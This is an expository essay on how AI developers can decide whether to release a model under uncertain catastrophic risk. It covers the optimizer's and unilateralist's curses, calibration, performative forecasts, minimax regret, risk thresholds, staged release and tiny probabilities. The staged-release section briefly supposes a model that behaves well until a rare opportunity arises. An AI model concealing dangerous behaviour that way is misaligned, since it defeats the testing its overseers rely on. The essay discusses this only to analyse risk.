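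The developer's own benefit may hardly shrink, because it receives all the revenue from customers it wins from the rival, even though society gains little from the switch. Trout describes the race for market share as one of the main distortions in the industry.

Competition between developers can lead to a bad outcome even if they care only about society. Suppose one release carries a 0.002 probability of catastrophe, and a second, similar release raises that probability to 0.00205 and adds $100 million in benefits.

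| Developers that release | Expected value for society |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| One | −$1.00 billion |
| Both | −$0.95 billion |

If each developer is certain that the other will release, each is right to release too, and together they cause an expected loss of $950 million that both could have avoided. An agreement or a regulator could prevent this by stopping both releases. Without either, a developer should release only if it is more than about 95 percent sure that its rival will release regardless, because releasing improves the expected outcome by about $50 million if the rival does go ahead but worsens it by $1 billion if the rival would have held back.

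## What selection and repeated releases do to the estimate

A developer often has several candidates for release, such as versions of a model from different stages of training. It can test them all and release the one that looks safest, or adjust a candidate that fails and test it again. Both are sensible, but they make the final estimate less trustworthy than if the developer had tested one candidate once, because the lowest of several estimates is often low by luck.

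### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

An estimate is unbiased if the estimates from repeated tests of the same model would average to that model's true risk. Estimates are calibrated if the average true risk of all the models that receive the same estimate equals that estimate. A developer reading a test report knows the result but not the true risk, so it needs calibration.

Suppose a model has a true risk of 0.002, twice the break-even probability in the running example, and a test reports either 0.0005 or 0.0035 with equal chance. The reports average 0.002, so the test is unbiased for this model. But if every model the developer tests has a true risk of 0.002, the test is not calibrated, because models with a report of 0.0005 are four times as dangerous as reported. An estimate can also be calibrated but biased, like that of the forecaster who gave 0.0005 to all 1,000 models and would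 have understated the 10 percent risk of the five dangerous ones every time.

An imperfect estimate cannot be both unbiased and calibrated. Unbiased estimates equal the true risk plus random error, so they vary more from model to model than the true risks do. Calibrated estimates vary less than the true risks, because each one equals the average true risk of the models that receive it. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) derives this formally, showing that an estimate has no error if it is both unbiased and Bayesian.

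### The safest-looking of ten candidates

Now suppose the developer has ten candidates, each with a true risk of 0.002. It tests each one once, with independent errors, and will release a candidate whose reported risk is below 0.001. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.9 percent. The developer then releases a model that it values at about $500 million and whose true expected loss is about $1 billion.

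*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that whenever people choose the option with the best estimate, and the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average be no better than its estimate, and usually worse. Here, the winner is the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

1. The winner's estimate is no higher than the estimate for the candidate that is truly safest.
2. The winner's true risk is no lower than the true risk of the safest candidate.
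3. The winner's true risk therefore exceeds its estimate by at least as much as the safest candidate's true risk exceeds its own estimate.
4. For the safest candidate, that gap averages zero over repeated tests, because its estimate is unbiased. For the winner, the gap must average zero or more.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's value is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction raised the average for three options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share their errors. If all ten reports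 were always low together or high together, the chance of a pass would fall from 99.9 to 50 percent.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the inflated value, not necessarily a bad choice. The developer could not have chosen better among the ten candidates, since all are equally dangerous. But it could also have withheld them all, which has a known value of zero, and the inflated estimate made it reject that option. Even a developer with one candidate faces this problem, because it releases the model only when the reported risk is low.

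Selection can also favor the wrong candidate when some estimates are less precise than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels contain random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. A developer that compares one thoroughly tested model with nine barely tested ones could make the same mistake.

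### Why Bayesian estimates escape

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior for the true values and update it on the estimates before choosing. Suppose that 20 percent of a developer's candidates have a true risk of 0.0005, which the test always reports correctly. The other 80 percent have a true risk of 0.002, which the test reports as 0.0005 or 0.002 with equal chance. Out of 100 candidates, about 60 are then reported at 0.0005, and 40 of those are the riskier kind. The average risk of the 60 is 0.0015, so the developer should withhold them. If 80 percent of candidates were the safer kind, those reported at 0.0005 would have an average risk of about 0.0007, and the developer should release them.

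These corrected estimates are calibrated, and they stay calibrated when the developer selects among candidates. A candidate with a low report has an average risk of 0.0015 whether it was the only one tested or the developer picked it from ten. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's general argument that a Bayesian estimate already takes the data fully into account, so it doesn't matter whether someone chose the case before or after seeing the results.

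The estimate must use all the results, however. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) shows that using only the winner's result can bring the bias back, depending on how the true values and the errors are correlated. Suppose the ten candidates come from one training run and share a single true risk, which has an 80 percent chance of being 0.0005 and a 20 percent chance of being 0.002. Nine candidates have a reported risk of 0.0035 and one has a reported risk of 0.0005. An analyst who sees only the low report will estimate the risk at 0.0007 and approve the release. But the other nine reports show that the risk is 0.002, because a candidate with a true risk of 0.0005 never gets a high report.

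Ben-Haim objects to the remedy because analysts need a source for the prior. In the example, the decision depended on whether 20 or 80 percent of candidates were safe, and no developer has a record of catastrophes from which to estimate that share. The winner is probably still the best of the ten, but a developer also needs to estimate its value to compare release with withholding. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that, in randomised experiments, the best correction for picking an option can differ from the best one for estimating its value.

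### Retesting and repairing

A developer can get the same false reassurance from a single model by testing it until it passes. With a true risk of 0.002 and independent errors, the model has a 94 percent chance of passing at least once in four tests and a 99.9 percent chance in ten. If the developer instead averages all ten reports, the average is below 0.001 only if at most one report is high, which has a 1.1 percent chance. Averaging doesn't help if all the tests miss the same failures.

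Bayesian methods don't protect a reader who learns of only the best test. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes earlier work showing that selection affects Bayesian conclusions when all the experiments share the same true value, as they do here. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran and the result of each.

Repairing a model between tests is better than simply trying again, because it can make the model safer. But the test that guided the repairs no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose a model has 60 flaws, each of which adds 0.00005 to the probability of catastrophe, for a total of 0.003. A test finds each flaw with a probability of one half, so the evaluator can get an unbiased estimate of the total risk by doubling the risk from the flaws found. The test finds 30 flaws and the developer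 fixes them. If the same test now finds nothing, the estimate is zero, but the true risk is 0.0015 and the release still has an expected loss of about $500 million.

If all flaws were equally easy to find, a new test with independent prompts would find about 15 of the remaining flaws and give an estimate close to 0.0015. In practice the first test probably finds the easier ones, so a new test of the same kind will find fewer than 15 and its estimate will be too low.

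### Several developers with the same choice

The optimistic estimate can also come from a different company. Suppose five developers can each release a similar model with a true risk of 0.002, and one release is enough to cause the harm. Each runs its own test, and all care only about the benefit to society. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one developer gets a report of 0.0005 and releases its model.

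Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an initiative, with independent errors, and anyone with a positive estimate goes ahead. If the true value is V, which is negative, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that somebody acts is

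1 − F(−V)^N.

If an initiative's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the errors, this chance is 16 percent with one person, about 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

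People can correct for the curse without talking to each other if each asks what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, and acts only if that value is positive. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve. A person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four should each require at least 1.

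The curse shrinks if the developers share information. The table shows the chance that a harmful release goes ahead under three rules when there are five developers.

| Rule | Reports of 0.0005 or 0.0035 | Bell-curve errors, true value one standard deviation below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 97% | 58% |
| All follow a majority vote | 50% | 3% |
| All act on their average estimate | 3% | 1% |

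Voting does little in the middle column because each vote is as likely to be wrong as right. Averaging works better because it uses the size of each estimate. If all five developers relied on one outside evaluator, there would be only one estimate and a 50 percent chance of release, without any vote.

Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this result applies to most real disputes, because people start with different priors and often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing evidence can also be dangerous, for example if the evidence is a working method for making a pathogen. A vote among the companies able to release a model would exclude those that had stopped developing such models because they thought them too dangerous.

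Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite error. If the true value were one standard deviation above zero, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one of the five blocked a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their peers, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this as a reason to reject their advice. This history is a good reason not to require consensus for everything, but it is weaker evidence about releases that could cause a catastrophe, because one bad decision there can outweigh many good ones.

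### Thirty releases

Small risks add up over many releases, as they do over many conversations with one model. If 30 releases each carry an independent 0.05 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.5 percent.

The total risk is not in itself a reason to stop. At a risk of 0.0005 per release, each release in the running example has an expected value of about $500 million, so 30 releases have an expected value of about $15 billion. Expected values add even if the risks are related. Deciding one release at a time is therefore still correct, as long as each estimate covers the risk added by that release and the benefits and losses of one release don't depend on what happens with the others.

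The estimates also have to be calibrated. If the developer picked each of the 30 models from ten candidates, all with a true risk of 0.002, the reported risk would still be 0.0005. Across the 30 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5.8 percent and the expected loss would be $30 billion.

The rule fails if a catastrophe would also end later benefits that the developer has left out of L. Suppose these benefits are worth $2 trillion and would come from much safer models that nobody has built yet. The full loss is then $3 trillion, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.00033. Each release with a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe now loses about $500 million in expectation, and all 30 releases together lose about $15 billion. Adding the later benefits to L corrects the rule.

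Losing later releases that are just as risky would not change the decision. Suppose each release has a benefit of $1 billion and a 0.0005 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which would end the developer's releases for good. With no limit on the number of releases, the developer would average 1,999 harmless ones before the catastrophe, so the series has an expected value of $999 billion. A 0.0005 chance of losing that is an expected loss of $499.5 million, which equals the expected value of the next release on its own. Any real series is limited and therefore worth less, so the developer should go ahead.

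### Models that never produce an outcome

A long series of releases would at least produce a record of outcomes, but the developer's decisions distort that record because the developer never finds out what a withheld model would have done. If it withholds every model with a forecast risk above 0.1 percent, it can't learn whether a forecast of 10 percent should have been 1 percent or zero.

Criminal courts have the same difficulty. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge grants bail. Judges choose whom to release, so the released defendants aren't a random sample. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), an algorithm trained on their records makes predictions for people whom a judge has already assessed, not for defendants in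 general.

For AI releases, this could make a good forecast look too high. Of the 1,000 models that all receive a forecast of 0.0005, five carry a 10 percent risk. Suppose human reviewers spot four of those five and the developer withholds them. The 996 released models have an average risk of about 0.0001, so over a long enough record the forecast would seem five times too high. If the developer then lowered the forecast to 0.0001 and dismissed the reviewers as unnecessary, its releases would carry an average risk of 0.0005.

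*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests trusting experts on the kinds of case where they consistently agree, and learning from outcomes elsewhere. That would keep the reviewers' knowledge in the forecast, but it couldn't show whether they were right. Releasing some of the rejected models at random would test their judgment, but no developer should take that risk. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder.

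### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 1 percent chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and the developer responds with safeguards that cut the risk to 0.05 percent. The warning was right and useful, but over many such cases the forecasts would look 20 times too high. Researchers call forecasts that influence what they predict performative predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought this effect made economic forecasting futile.

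A medical example shows how this can mislead evaluators. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. It therefore withholds treatment from those with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited most. They die sooner, as predicted, so the predictions look excellent. Conversely, if a prediction leads to better treatment, its accuracy drops, and the hospital may abandon a policy that was saving lives. Under simplified assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

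Sometimes no single forecast can be right. If the developer adds safeguards whenever the forecast is at least 0.001, and safeguards reduce the risk from 0.01 to 0.0005, then any forecast that triggers them is too high and any lower forecast is too low. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can choose between forecasts at random can still be very close to calibrated, but that the result may be undesirable. Here, the forecaster could announce slightly less than 0.001 for about 5 percent of models and slightly more for the rest. The average risk would then be about 0.001, as forecast. But 5 percent of the models would have no safeguards, and the average risk would be twice what it would be if the forecaster always announced the higher number.

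A better solution is to give a separate forecast for each action, such as 0.01 without safeguards and 0.0005 with them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts can be correct whatever the developer decides, as long as they affect the outcome only through that decision. But observers can check only the forecast for the action the developer takes. If the developer always adds safeguards, they can't check whether the 0.01 was right.

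Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail to reward honesty here. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk with safeguards is 0.0005 but reports 0.01. The developer withholds the model, no catastrophe can follow, and the forecaster's prediction of zero risk for a withheld model earns a perfect score. An honest forecast would have led to a release and a small expected penalty. Under certain conditions, combining the developer's payoff with a suitably scaled proper score removes this incentive, because a forecaster whose exaggeration prevented a release worth $500 million would share in the loss.

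## Decision rules for uncertain probabilities and costs

After tests, risk models and forecasts, a developer may still have only ranges for the probability and cost of a catastrophe. One team might put the probability at 0.00001 and another at 0.01. In the running example, the release is worth about $990 million at the first probability and loses about $9 billion at the second. A developer willing to average the two probabilities can still use the break-even rule. Decision theorists have other rules for people who don't trust such an average, or who want to know how much the decision depends on it.

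### Break-even analysis and decision curves

If the cost of a catastrophe is uncertain, the developer can calculate the cost at which the decision would change and check whether it falls within the range of estimates. At a catastrophe probability of 0.00005, a release worth $1 billion is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost less than about $20 trillion. If cost estimates run from $200 billion to $5 trillion, the release is worthwhile across the whole range, and the developer doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. At a probability of 0.0005, the decision changes at about $2 trillion, which is inside the range, so the developer does need to resolve it.

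Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, extended this idea to the evaluation of medical tests. They reasoned that the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment shows how the patient weighs the two possible mistakes. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20 percent risk of cancer, but not below, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold probability t, the net benefit of a test is

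(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, and it converts unnecessary treatments into the same unit as detected cases. The analyst repeats the calculation for many thresholds and plots the results beside those for treating everyone and treating no one.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, drew a decision curve for 740 men, of whom 192 had prostate cancer. Using a statistical model to choose men for biopsy was better than a biopsy for everyone at thresholds above about 10 percent, and better than no biopsies at thresholds up to about 90 percent. Vickers and colleagues estimated that men's thresholds lie between 10 and 40 percent. The model was worth using throughout that range, so a doctor didn't need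 to know a particular man's threshold.

In release decisions, withholding a model corresponds to treatment and the threshold is the break-even probability, so the threshold odds are B/L. Suppose the earlier test still flags 50 of 1,000 models, and those 50 have an average risk of 1 percent, but the other 950 have an average risk of 0.01 percent instead of none. Withholding the flagged models prevents 0.5 catastrophes on average and gives up 49.5 harmless releases. The table shows the net benefit for all 1,000 models, measured in catastrophes avoided, with releasing everything set at zero.

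| Cost of a catastrophe | Withhold the flagged models | Withhold every model |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.25 | −4.40 |
| $1 trillion | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| $5 trillion | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| $50 trillion | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Following the test is the best of the three policies if a catastrophe costs between about $100 billion and $10 trillion. At lower costs the developer should ignore the flags and release everything, and at higher costs it should release nothing.

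Decision curves are hard to apply here because nobody knows how many of the flagged models would have caused a catastrophe. Vickers and colleagues show how to draw a curve from the forecasts alone when outcomes are missing, but this assumes the forecasts are calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how a miscalibrated model can mislead. If someone divided all of a model's predictions by ten, it would rank patients exactly as before, but a man with a 40 percent risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4 percent and decline the biopsy. Decision curves are a good way to handle disagreement about costs, but they don't help when a probability may be wrong by a factor of ten.

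### Minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski studies policy choices in which the evidence supports a range of possibilities but doesn't establish probabilities within that range. One rule for such choices is minimax regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines an action's regret as how much less valuable it is than the best available action, given the true state of the world. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

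If the probability could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01, the developer should withhold the model under this rule, because withholding has the smaller worst-case regret. If it releases the model and the probability is 0.01, it loses $9.0 billion that it could have avoided. If it withholds the model and the probability is 0.00001, it gives up $0.99 billion.

A partial release does slightly better if harm and benefit both scale with the share of customers who get the model. With a share s, the regret is s × $9.01 billion at the high probability and (1 − s) × $0.99 billion at the low one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

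s = 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.01),

or about 10 percent. The worst regret is then $0.89 billion. The formula is the one Manski gives for dividing patients between two treatments when doctors don't know which is better. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that a planner who cares about the square of regret, and so minds large mistakes more, should always divide the patients, however narrow the range.

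The assumption that risk scales with the number of customers given access is a strong one for an AI release, because an attacker needs only one account. If the same catastrophe were just as likely with access limited to 10 percent of customers, a partial release would keep all of the risk and only a tenth of the benefit, which is worse than a full release at every probability in the range. The assumption is more plausible for accidents, such as an agent damaging the systems it works on.

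The answer also depends heavily on the top of the range.

| Highest probability in the range | Worst regret from release | Worst regret from withholding | Share that minimises the worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | $0.50 billion | $0.99 billion | 66% |
| 0.002 | $1.0 billion | $0.99 billion | 50% |
| 0.01 | $9.0 billion | $0.99 billion | 10% |
| 0.1 | $99 billion | $0.99 billion | 1% |

Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.00001 to zero would barely change the minimax regret recommendation. The rule also ignores which part of the range looks more likely. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident that the probability is 0.00001 and assigns the other 5 percent to 0.01. The average probability is then about 0.0005, and a full release has an expected value of about $490 million, but minimax regret still recommends a 10 percent release.

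Manski defends the rule as one for people who can't credibly give a figure like 95 percent. He thinks researchers should derive the range from data and assumptions they can defend, and let society decide what counts as a loss. He has used the rule for climate policy, where several dozen groups run different models and nobody can show which is best. He accepts that the result is only a reasonable choice, not a provably optimal one. For AI catastrophes, though, the data hardly constrain the top of the range, and a developer that wants to release its model can make the rule favour release by leaving out the most pessimistic estimate.

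Another oddity of the rule is that adding an option the developer rejects can change its choice. With a range up to 0.0015, release has a worst regret of $0.50 billion, compared with $0.99 billion for withholding, so the developer releases. If a replacement project becomes available that would gain $0.6 billion if the model is dangerous and lose $0.2 billion if it is safe, the worst regret of release rises to $1.1 billion, because the developer could have chosen the replacement. Withholding stays at $0.99 billion and the replacement has $1.19 billion, so the developer now withholds.

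Minimax regret is more useful for setting the pass mark of a test. Manski shows that the regret of a test-based decision equals the probability of a mistake times the loss from it. Suppose the risk is either 0.00001 or 0.01. A test that wrongly passes 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones has a worst regret of about $0.90 billion. A stricter pass mark might wrongly pass 3 percent and wrongly fail 30 percent, which would lower the worst regret to about $0.30 billion even though the test makes more mistakes in total.

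### Judging by the worst probability

Many people prefer to bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and have the same preference when betting on black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. A common model assigns the decision-maker a set of probabilities and values each action by its expected utility under the probabilities in the set that are worst for that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four main challenges to expected utility theory.

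If the set of probabilities runs from 0.00001 to 0.01, releasing the model is worth −$9.0 billion at worst and withholding it is worth zero, so the developer should withhold it. The same is true whenever the set includes any probability above 0.001, even if only one forecaster in a hundred believes it. Reassuring test results would change the decision only if they removed every probability above 0.001 from the set.

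A milder version takes a weighted average of the worst and best values. The developer would then release the model only if the worst case had a weight below 9.9 percent. Under another version, the developer leaves the status quo only for an alternative that is better at every probability in the set. With the range above, the developer would also withhold a new model under this rule. But if the same model were already on sale, the developer would keep selling it, because withdrawal isn't better at every probability either.

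The preference for inaction comes partly from assuming that withholding is safe. Suppose instead the model could find and repair software flaws, and releasing it would prevent a $1 trillion attack that otherwise has a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. The worst-case expected value of withholding is then −$20 billion, and the rule favours release.

Manski notes that a developer using this kind of rule judges an action only by its worst possible outcome, whereas one using minimax regret compares the outcome with what they could have achieved. The rule makes most sense for someone who has a duty to protect others from a loss they never agreed to risk. Even then, the most pessimistic credible estimate alone determines the decision, so the main dispute is about which estimates are credible.

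### Fixed risk tolerances

Many industries set a limit in advance instead of making a new calculation for each decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration says that any failure condition that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They divided that tenth among an assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions, which gives one in a billion for each. At that rate, a fleet that flies three million hours a year would suffer a particular failure of this kind about once in 330 years.

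Little of this carries over to AI, which has no accident record to start from, no agreed list of failure conditions, and no clear replacement for the flight hour. A limit of one catastrophe per billion messages would allow two or three catastrophes a day at ChatGPT's volume of 2.5 billion messages a day. Keeping the annual risk below 0.001 would require a limit of about one in a quadrillion per message, which nobody could verify. A limit per year or per release makes more sense, but it requires the estimate of catastrophic risk that developers find hard to make.

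Risk limits in other industries differ too much to settle which limit to use for AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, cites a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year. Some limits also become stricter as the accident gets larger. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 0.00001/N² a year, which is one in a quadrillion a year for a million deaths.

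A fixed tolerance can also wrongly block or allow a release because it doesn't account for that release's benefits. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 per release. A model with a 0.0005 probability of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would fail even if its release had an expected net value of about $500 million. A trivial product worth $10 million, with a 0.00009 probability of causing the same catastrophe, would pass despite an expected net loss of about $80 million. Koessler and colleagues answer that whoever sets the limit should consider the benefits then. Setting it early also prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate. This is a strong argument when the company estimating the benefits also receives them. But a single limit still can't reflect the different benefits of a cancer researcher's tool and a toy.

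Some regulators allow for this by setting two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.0005 probability of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which puts it in a similar middle band, and a safeguard would halve that probability. The safeguard would save $250 million in expectation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it if it cost $400 million, but a regulator might well require it.

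Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues propose a three-step procedure that uses risk limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, which developers can test for more easily.

1. Set the limit, for example a 0.0001 probability per year that the model enables an epidemic.
2. Build a risk model that links what an AI model can do to the probability of harm. Suppose it gives 0.00002 if the AI model can explain published methods, and 0.0003 if it can also guide a novice through laboratory work.
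3. Place the capability threshold where the risk would pass the limit, which here is the ability to guide a novice, and find safeguards that bring it back down. Safeguards that stop 80 percent of misuse would reduce 0.0003 to 0.00006.

The company can then test each release for laboratory guidance without re-estimating the probability of an epidemic. Thresholds for different dangers can also reflect the same level of risk. Without a common limit, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley also want quantitative limits, so that developers can tell when they are getting close to them.

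But if the risk model is wrong, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and passing the test will look more reassuring than it should. In the example, the developer would exceed its limit if the true risk were twice the estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They also expect companies to produce low estimates in order to pass, so they suggest using outside assessors, or separate experts for each step of an attack, who would find it harder to influence the total. However, a company that treats the limit as one consideration among many can still find reasons to exceed it, so this approach loses some of the discipline that made a fixed limit attractive.

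### Staged release and delay

A developer that is unsure of the probability may be able to learn more before deciding whether to release. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a model's risk is 0.0001 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.01. Release is worth $0.90 billion in the first case and −$9.01 billion in the second, so its expected value is about −$1.1 billion. If the developer had to decide now, it should withhold the model.

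Now suppose the developer can run a pilot with vetted customers for $80 million. Near misses and minor incidents during the pilot would expose 90 percent of dangerous models, but the pilot would also raise a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. The developer releases the model only if the pilot raises no alarm.

| Case | Probability | Value of release | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no alarm | 0.72 | $0.90 billion | $0.65 billion |
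| Dangerous, no alarm | 0.02 | −$9.01 billion | −$0.18 billion |
| Any alarm, so no release | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The total is $470 million. The pilot might itself cause a catastrophe, and if it carries a hundredth of the risk of a full release, this adds another $21 million in expected cost. After both costs, the plan is worth about $370 million, compared with zero for withholding the model. The pilot's information has value because it can change the decision. If the pilot exposed only half of dangerous models, release would still carry an expected loss after a clean result, and the developer would have wasted the money spent on the pilot. The pilot has to expose about 70 percent of dangerous models to pay for itself.

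The pilot loses much of its benefit if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. A dangerous model in this pilot has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, so a clean pilot would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at almost exactly 20 percent. This happens when a model behaves well until it gets some rare opportunity, or when a single attacker works quietly until the attack. A pilot can still help if testers look for the underlying ability instead of waiting for harm. For example, they might find that the model can design a pathogen even though no one has made one.

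A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them. Suppose it skips the pilot and does a full release, and that minor incidents expose every dangerous model after a month. If the developer sells access through its own servers, it can then withdraw the model. The dangerous case brings only one month's benefit and one month's risk, a loss of about $0.75 billion instead of $9.01 billion, and the average value of the release rises to about $570 million. If the developer publishes the weights, it gets the same information after a month but can't withdraw the model, so the average value stays at −$1.1 billion. Giving the weights to a small group first is no safer unless every recipient keeps them secret.

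A developer that may eventually publish its model's weights can sell access first and observe the results. Researchers and small companies would go without the weights in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only while the developer is still learning something that could change its decision.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

All of these rules become harder to apply when the probability is tiny and the loss is huge. A release worth $1 billion that carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of human extinction is a bad choice for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 10^21 dollars. Some philosophers accept such conclusions, while others think a rule that lets one chance in a trillion outweigh everything else must be wrong.

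One argument for expected value is that small risks are rarely taken only once. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximize expected value in every decision if they considered the whole series of decisions it belongs to. For example, 10,000 decisions that each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster together carry about a 10 percent chance of at least one disaster. The argument is less persuasive when the chance is one in a trillion, because even a million such decisions would carry a combined risk of only one in a million, and that is too few decisions for the outcomes to average out.

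A second argument doesn't depend on repetition. Compare a year of misery for certain with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. The second seems worse. A 99.8 percent chance of 100 years seems worse again. Continue for 50,000 steps, with ten times as many years and a 0.1 percent smaller probability each time, and the chance of any misery at all falls below 1 in 10^21. If every step made things worse, this remote chance is worse than the certain year. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell the story with happy years, which a devil offers to someone on their deathbed. They prove that every theory must do one of three things:

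- accept that a remote enough chance can outweigh any certainty, which they call recklessness
- say that at some point no increase in the stakes can make up for a slight fall in probability, which they call timidity
- reject transitivity, the principle that any option better than B must also beat whatever B beats

The main argument against recklessness is that, as Barrett warns in *In Defence of Moderation*, it would have people spend their lives pursuing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. A developer could find such remote possibilities on both sides of a release decision. Releasing a model might lead to extinction by some unforeseen route, and withholding it might prevent the discovery that would have averted extinction. If each has a probability of around one in a trillion, the decision depends on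 which guess is slightly larger.

One decision rule treats very small probabilities as zero and then maximises expected value as usual. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* supports the rule by arguing that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. This fairly describes a forecaster choosing between one in a billion and one in a trillion. But coarse evidence is equally compatible with a probability above zero, and rounding down is the less cautious choice when the loss is enormous.

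Ignoring small probabilities also creates inconsistencies. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and a release has a 0.0005 probability of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, made up of 1,000 separate routes with a probability of one in two million each. An analyst who treats the catastrophe as one event counts an expected loss of $500 million, while one who lists the routes separately ignores them all and counts no loss. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is above the cut-off, but then the result depends on how the analyst groups them.

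The same difficulty arises over time. If the chance of dying on one short drive is one in 10 million, a driver with this cut-off has no reason to wear a seat belt on any trip, even though the risk adds up to 0.4 percent over 40,000 trips. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) adds that people who exclude an outcome become indifferent to how likely and how bad it is. A developer with a cut-off of one in a million would treat a 0.0000009 probability of killing a thousand people the same as a 0.0000009 probability of killing everyone, and wouldn't spend a dollar to remove either risk.

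Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into a thousand routes no longer removes it from consideration, because the routes are all grouped at the bad end of the ranking. A free safeguard is also worth having again, since it breaks a tie. But with a cut-off of 0.001, a developer following this rule would prefer a model with a 0.000999 probability of causing human extinction to an equally useful one with a 0.001001 probability of causing a $1 million lawsuit, because only the extinction falls entirely within the ignored share.

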